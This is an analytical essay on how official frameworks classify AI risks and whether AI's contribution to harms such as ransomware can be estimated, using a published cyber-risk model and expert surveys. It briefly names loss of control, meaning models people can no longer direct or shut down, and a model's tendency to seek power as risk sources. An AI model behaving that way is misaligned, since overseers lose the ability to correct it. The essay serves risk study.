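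Three official texts divide the dangers of AI in different ways. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out rules on safety and security to help companies comply with the AI Act. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) proposed its terms in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024). The third is the *International AI Safety Report*.

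The EU code comes closest to distinguishing hazards from risk factors. It requires companies to assess four risks. Three of them (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) are risks "from enabling" something, which treats AI as a risk factor. The fourth is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

The code also uses a broad term for causes, "systemic risk source", which means a factor that might give rise to a systemic risk "alone or in combination with other factors". A source could therefore be either a hazard or a risk factor. The examples include a model's tendency to seek power, the number of its users and the vulnerability of the society around it. A disaster planner would class the last two as exposure and vulnerability. Under the code, types of risk can overlap and one risk can trigger another. These connections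 matter little to a company judging whether each risk is acceptable, but they would matter to anyone who tried to add the risks up.

The OECD uses "hazard" in another sense. beSpacific quotes the OECD's definition of an AI hazard as an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". An incident is a case in which the system has "directly or indirectly" led to harm, such as injury or damage to critical infrastructure. The OECD therefore distinguishes hazards from incidents by whether harm has occurred. A false missile alarm that an AI system raised and officers dismissed would probably be an AI hazard, and so would a chatbot that could help a terrorist.

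Bengio and colleagues sorted risks mainly by how they arise, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They placed loss of control among the malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability. Their "systemic risks" come from the way AI changes behaviour and institutions "rather than directly from AI capabilities". In the AI Act, by contrast, a systemic risk must be specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities". The two meanings are nearly opposite, as they noted themselves. (Yoshua Bengio chaired the report and also one of the working groups behind the EU code.)

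| | AI that escapes human control | People who use AI to attack | Gradual loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | A specified risk | Mostly under the other three specified risks | Not specified, but companies must look for other risks to society |
| OECD | A hazard until it causes harm, then an incident | The same | Covered only if it could lead to a listed harm, such as harm to communities |
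| *International AI Safety Report* | Malfunction | Malicious use | Partly covered, under systemic risks to jobs and autonomy |

None of these schemes makes clear how to classify the war that began on bad advice. In the *International AI Safety Report*, the bad advice would be a malfunction, but excessive trust in a machine is a risk to human autonomy, which the report classes as systemic. According to Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, "loss of control" has no agreed meaning, although the term appears in a Californian bill, companies' safety policies and the EU code. Before comparing figures from these sources, an analyst has to check what each one counted.

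## Whether AI's contribution to other risks can be estimated

Analysts of nuclear war combine the chances of smaller failures, and climate researchers compare the same place in hot and cool years. The argument for using such methods on AI has five premises:

1. There is a record of relevant cases.
2. Analysts can measure the amount of AI, as they measure degrees of warming.
3. They can describe a baseline without it.
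4. Its effect stays stable for long enough to estimate.
5. People don't change their behaviour in ways that cancel the estimate.

If all five held, an analyst could estimate AI's share of a risk much as an epidemiologist estimates the share of lung cancer due to smoking. None holds completely, but some come much closer than others, and how close they come depends a lot on the harm. Cybercrime is probably the most favourable case, and researchers have already modelled it in detail.

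### A ransomware model from start to finish

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI adds to the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. In its worked example, gangs of about ten criminals attack small and medium-sized companies. A gang breaks in through software that the company has failed to update, copies the company's data, encrypts its files, and demands money to unlock the files and keep the data private.

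The baseline is the yearly loss if the gangs get no useful help from AI:

gangs × attacks per gang × chance of success × cost per success

= 10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million = about $102 million

The 6.4 per cent comes from multiplying the chances of nine steps:

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Break in | 60% |
| Run the gang's own code | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Explore the network | about 80% |
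| Move to other machines | 65% |
| Collect data | 90% |
| Control the malware from outside | 90% |
| Copy the data out | about 90% |
| Encrypt the files and disable backups | 80% |

The estimated chance of each step assumes that the earlier steps have worked. This matters because some companies are easier to attack than others. Suppose half of them are easy targets, where each of two steps works 90 per cent of the time, and half are hard targets, where each works 10 per cent of the time. Each step works half the time on average, and multiplying these averages gives a 25 per cent chance that both work. The correct figure is 41 per cent, because a gang that gets past the first step is probably attacking an easy target, so the second step then works 82 per cent of the time. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists such dependencies among the main obstacles to quantifying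 AI risk, along with missing historical data and the difficulty of realistic tests.

The cost of a successful attack is $650,000 for recovery plus $165,000 for ransom, assuming that 30 per cent of victims pay an average of $550,000. The $550,000 is uncertain because Murray and colleagues took an average payment of $106,000 from a 2025 survey, treated it as a median, and scaled it up by the ratio of mean to median ransom demands in an earlier survey. If $106,000 was already the mean, the cost of an attack falls by only 16 per cent, because most of the cost is recovery.

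They also checked the result against outside evidence. They assumed that about 3,000 people carry out attacks with ransomware rented from larger gangs. If all of them earned as much as the gangs in the model, they would collect about $600 million a year in ransoms. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the worldwide total for 2024 at $813 million.

To add AI, Murray and colleagues used two sets of test tasks: Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. They showed experts a task and asked how each number in the model would change if attackers had an AI system that could complete that task and all the easier ones. Nine human experts gave 50 estimates each for the ransomware example, with upper and lower limits. For the other eight scenarios, the team used five simulated experts, which were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with instructions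 to answer as specialists of different kinds. The simulated experts also did the ransomware example, and their answers gave these yearly losses:

| AI available to the gangs | 5% of results are below | Most likely | 5% of results are above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Able to complete every test task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

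The small gap between the $103 million estimate and the $102 million baseline is not a reliable measure of how much difference the AI of 2025 made, because the baseline multiplies single best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a much higher average. When Murray and colleagues compared averages with averages, the estimated loss rose. The human experts expected a far larger rise than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large.

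### The record of cases

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts on cyberattacks can consult decades of breach reports and lists of software flaws, whereas experts on biological attacks mostly have to reason about attacks that never happened. Similarly, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports many incidents of AI-assisted crime, with numbers growing rapidly, but the evidence for catastrophic risks comes mainly from capability tests and expert opinion.

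Even for cybercrime, records are incomplete because gangs publicise only their successes and companies hide attacks to protect their reputations. Analysts need a good count of failed attacks to calculate the chance of success, so nobody can calculate it reliably. The records also seldom show how much an attacker relied on AI.

An analyst can't express AI's effect as a multiple if the baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers who attack the machinery of a uranium plant. If none do so today, doubling their number still gives none, so the analyst has to guess an absolute number.

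Some critics see a more fundamental problem than missing data. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that advanced AI involves "radical uncertainty", meaning that people can't conceive of all the relevant events. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), nobody can do the same for general-purpose systems in open-ended settings. This is a good reason not to treat the sum of nine scenarios as the total risk from AI-assisted hacking, but it doesn't make the ransomware estimate worse, because people have long known how ransomware works.

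### How much AI is there?

AI has no unit equivalent to a degree of warming, which is the same amount everywhere and which anyone can measure with a thermometer. There are at least three candidates for such a unit.

*Training compute* is the number of calculations used to build a model. It is convenient for regulators because developers can count it before they release the model. But engineers keep improving their methods, so the same amount of compute produces a better model each year. Training compute also doesn't account for what people add later, such as software tools, or for who uses the model.

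*Capability scores* are closer to the harm, because hacking puzzles at least resemble real hacking, but Bengio and colleagues found that test results alone can't reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. Of the nine cyber scenarios, phishing had the largest estimated increase from the AI of 2025, which helps attackers write personal messages. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to deceive people, so they fit this scenario least well.

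Harm may also rise unevenly with a model's score. The simulated experts thought that the AI of 2025 gave attackers little help with sophisticated break-ins at large infrastructure sites, but that a system able to complete every test task probably would help them. A model's score could therefore double with little effect on this risk, and a small further rise could then increase the risk greatly.

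The *extent of use* comes closest to what epidemiologists mean by exposure. For ransomware, the relevant measure is how many attackers use AI and for which steps, since students who write essays with a chatbot add nothing to the risk. This is hard to measure with surveys because criminals rarely answer them.

Climate researchers also have to choose a measure, since a drought and a heatwave may affect conflict differently, but if they choose temperature, they have a well-defined quantity. There is no single quantity for "AI" against which risk could be graphed. An analyst can still find a reasonable measure for one harm at a time, such as the share of alarms on which officers follow a program's advice.

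### A world without AI

Ord's imaginary button can rule out a war between great powers. A similar button for AI would remove the chatbot that helps an attacker, but also the spam filter that blocks the attacker's emails and the program that finds a software flaw before the attacker does. Medicine, wages, schools and armies would change too. Other technologies might take over some of the work, but nobody can say which.

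Analysts may not even know whether AI raises or lowers a risk overall. Suppose AI adds between 1 and 3 percentage points to the chance of a disaster by helping attackers, and removes between 1 and 3 points by helping defenders. Analysts would then know each effect to within a factor of three, which is exceptionally precise for this field, but the net effect could still be anything from a 2-point increase to a 2-point decrease.

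Nuclear weapons pose the same problem. Baum (2018), in *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War*, asks whether the world would be safer with or without them. They might make major wars rarer, through deterrence, but also deadlier. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without nuclear weapons a major war comes once in 50 years and kills 30 million people, an average of 600,000 deaths a year. If such a war comes once in 200 years with nuclear weapons and kills 200 million, the average is a million a year and the weapons do harm overall. If it comes only once in 400 years, the average is 500,000 and they save lives. Baum had once used a similar calculation to argue for rapid disarmament, but by 2018 he was no longer convinced that his analysis was correct.

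The ransomware model avoids the problem by removing much less. Its baseline is a world in which the attackers' AI can't complete even the easiest test task, but everything else is the same. Murray and colleagues could estimate this world from crime figures for the previous two or three years, before many attackers used AI. This will get harder as more attackers adopt AI, because new figures will include its effects and old figures will cover kinds of crime that have since changed.

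A better approach is to estimate the effect of one use of AI in one institution. Suppose a company that makes DNA to order wants to know whether an AI program would improve its screening. It could take 10,000 past orders, add 100 dangerous sequences, and screen them all with both the old procedure and the new one. If the old procedure misses ten of the dangerous sequences and the new one misses four, the program stops six more in every hundred. The same test would show whether the program also rejects more harmless orders. The result would be enough for the company to decide whether to buy the program, but it wouldn't show how AI affects the risk of a pandemic.

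In 2023 the National Academies took a similar view of nuclear risk. They thought that narrow questions, such as whether a detector at a border crossing would notice a certain level of radiation, might be easier to answer than questions about the overall risk. For AI, a regulator could also compare the release of one new model with a decision to withhold it. If attackers can already download an equally good model, the difference may be tiny, however dangerous the technology is. (The answers to such narrow questions don't simply add up, because the uses of AI can interact.)

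### Estimates that go out of date

The inputs to the ransomware model changed quickly. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 12.5 per cent of the Cybench tasks, and in 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed about 55 per cent. Ransomware also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Between 2020 and 2023, LockBit, then a leading brand of ransomware, brought in an average of about $53,000 per attack in the United States. After police disrupted LockBit in February 2024, its users received about $30,000 per payment that year and about $5,000 in 2025.

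METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress by *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Length is measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days over the full period since 2019. The faster rate multiplies the horizon by about 17 in a year, and the slower rate by less than 4, so a forecast depends heavily on which period's trend the analyst extends.

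In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that limit. Researchers trying to relate time horizons to some harm would therefore have usable figures for older models but little more than a minimum for the newest, which people worry about most. METR can write longer tasks, but someone has to measure how long skilled people take to do them, and the models may have improved again by then. Time horizons also measure a model's ability at the tasks in the test, not how dangerous it is.

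Forecasts that extend a trend can also be badly wrong. In the early 1980s the mathematician Bernard Bereanu modelled nuclear war caused by false alarms. According to Baum, Bereanu assumed that missiles would keep getting faster, leaving less and less time to check an alarm, and concluded that nuclear war would eventually happen "with probability 1". Missile speeds have hardly changed since. Bengio and colleagues thought that AI progress by 2030 could plausibly stop near its present level, continue or speed up dramatically, so an analyst can't safely assume any one trend.

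One partial solution is to estimate how harm depends on capability instead of estimating the effect of a particular model. Murray and colleagues did this when they asked about AI that could complete tasks at several levels of difficulty. When a new model appears, an analyst can use its score to find the estimated harm. This works only if new models don't complete every task and criminals keep working in roughly the same way.

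### When people react

The ransomware model leaves out how companies would respond once attacks became more common. Murray and colleagues defended this by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true at first, but the omission matters more over longer periods.

Suppose AI doubles the number of attacks, but companies respond by updating their software more promptly, so each attack is half as likely to succeed. The loss stays at $102 million. Someone who looked only at the losses would conclude that AI had no effect, although companies would be paying for the extra protection and would have lost twice as much without it. Attackers also adapt. The gang Cl0p used to both encrypt and steal data, but now it increasingly just steals it, so better backups offer less protection against the gang.

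A forecast can change how people prepare for a storm, but it doesn't affect the storm. Nuclear analysts have to account for reactions by both the country at risk and its adversaries. The National Academies warned in 2024 that adversaries may change their plans when the United States reduces its own weaknesses. An estimate that ignores reactions can still be useful if its condition is clear, as in "losses will double if companies do nothing". If the companies then act and losses don't double, the forecast will look bad even though the warning may have worked.

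### Nuclear estimates have similar faults

Someone who wants to estimate AI's contribution can argue that AI differs from nuclear and climate risk only in degree. Nuclear analysts publish estimates even though several of these premises fail for them too. Nuclear powers have never fought each other with nuclear weapons. Baum traced the first public analyses of the probability of such a war to 1981, and later estimates vary enormously. In 2008 Hellman put the chance of a war from a Cuba-style crisis at between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year. In 2013 Lundgren, who also counted false alarms and conventional wars, calculated a 61 per cent chance that nuclear war could have broken out during the Cold War, or about 2 per cent a year. A 1985 study used inputs that its two researchers called "deliberately arbitrary". Climate researchers have much better data, but they still disagree about how drought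 affects conflict.

The reply succeeds on the lack of a record, people's reactions and the difficulty of setting a baseline. Analysts of nuclear war broke it into steps and found evidence for some of them. Analysts of AI-assisted attacks can do the same, and for ransomware they have far more cases than anyone has for nuclear war. Generals and terrorists adapt at least as much as hackers do. An overall baseline is hard to describe for both nuclear weapons and AI, but narrower ones are available for both.

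The reply is much weaker on measurement and stability. When Barrett and colleagues modelled mistaken launches in 2013, they used false-alarm counts that were thirty years old and assumed that the rate hadn't changed. That assumption was bold but not absurd for radar. Nobody would estimate what AI adds to hacking from programs that were even three years old. The reply is right that the difference is one of degree, but it is large enough that an estimate for AI may be useless within a year or two.

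The comparison also gives only limited support to AI estimates, because the nuclear estimates aren't very good. One ranges from 0.02 to 7 per cent a year. If AI estimates are only as reliable as that, they may help people compare policies, but they can't show how large the risk is.

### Other attempts, and how much experts disagree

Law and policy have moved ahead of the methods. The EU's code of practice requires companies to model serious risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what those are. They drew on a workshop of 22 experts and listed open questions, including how to validate a model and who should maintain it. (Murray and two others who built the ransomware model were among the paper's writers, so it isn't an independent review of that model.)

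The scenario method has been compared with a second approach, which uses Bayesian networks to set limits on acceptable risk. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The ransomware model is also a Bayesian network, so the two approaches have a lot in common. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends these networks because they accept plausible ranges instead of single numbers and don't need a history of catastrophes. But without that history, the probabilities come from experts, and nobody can check them against events.

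Other researchers have tried less precise methods. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues that places each risk in broad probability bands. They also describe work by Halstead and Righetti on questions such as how much AI would raise the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist if it helped more science students make a virus. Murray, Barrett and colleagues designed their own method for attacks, manipulation and loss of control. They don't claim it works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as lost jobs, so it doesn't cover the slow routes to catastrophe that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit describe.

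On ransomware, the nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about the chances of individual steps, partly because a chance can't exceed 100 per cent, while the number of gangs has no obvious limit. The chance that victims would pay was among the most disputed. Some experts thought that a system good at hacking might also find more damaging data to threaten victims with, or write more persuasive demands. Others replied that payment depends on company policy, and that professional negotiators would outdo any AI. One expert seems to have ignored the baseline and given a figure a third as large, and another gave the same answer for the easiest and hardest tasks.

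Experts don't always know when they are likely to be wrong, either. If they did, we would expect them to give wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. Some of the nine largely did this, with a correlation of up to 0.8 between the width of their ranges and their distance from the average, but at least one hardly did, with a correlation of 0.08.

In a larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in three rounds, letting them see one another's answers and revise their own. For 18 of the risks, the experts' average estimate was at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments continued their existing practices. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The average for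 "dangerous capabilities" was 21.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4. That interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average, not the spread of opinions, so it can be narrow even if some experts answer 1 per cent and others 80.

The threshold also combines very different harms. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so by their standards a million deaths are about a hundred times as bad as a $100 billion loss. The 18 risks aren't independent, since a virus designed with AI could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues said that the figures summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies.

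### Which results to use

Some safety researchers would assess risk without numbers. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends a method for finding which causes of accidents a company needs to control. It argues that qualitative expert judgement may be best where data are sparse, because quantitative methods can fail for unprecedented events. This kind of analysis can find a missing safeguard, but it can't show how much adding it would reduce the risk.

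Point estimates are the least useful kind of number. Murray and colleagues advised against using their exact figures to make decisions. A point estimate is reasonable for something narrow and countable, such as the number of dangerous DNA orders missed in a test, but not for AI's overall contribution to pandemics or war.

A range reflects uncertainty better than a single figure, but it may be too wide to answer the question. The simulated experts' range of $9 million to $1.7 billion extends far below the $102 million baseline, so by itself it doesn't show that AI made ransomware worse. The range can still support a decision that would be the same at any value within it. For example, a programme that cost $500,000 a year and prevented a tenth of the losses would be worthwhile even if losses were only $9 million.

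Rankings can be more reliable than totals when the same error affects every item in the list. As with burst pipes in a reactor, halving the gangs' chance of breaking in halves the expected loss, whatever its size, so a company can compare two defences without knowing the total.

Rankings across different scenarios are less reliable, because the errors may differ. For two of the nine scenarios, the model gave a lower risk with the AI of 2025 than with no AI. The simulated experts thought that clumsy tools might get in skilled attackers' way, but part of the fall had nothing to do with AI. For quantities, the model calculates an average as

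(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the baseline for some quantity runs from 1 to 100 and the most likely value is 10, the average is 23.5. If a simulated expert narrows the range to between 5 and 20 but leaves the most likely value at 10, the average falls to 10.8 and the estimated risk drops by more than half. The simulated experts often narrowed the ranges this way, so a ranking of the nine scenarios partly reflects how they expressed uncertainty.

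Early-warning indicators may be the most useful results, because analysts can use them without knowing the total risk. If experts agree that one difficult step keeps small gangs from attacking power stations, analysts can watch for the first AI model that completes a realistic version of that step, and for the first small gang that attempts it. Governments can decide in advance how to respond to either event.

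Such measurements can also show that a model is bad. Murray, Barrett and colleagues point out that if a model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly losses barely change, analysts know they need to review it. Analysts would also have to count attempted attacks and spending on defence, since losses can stay flat when companies protect themselves.
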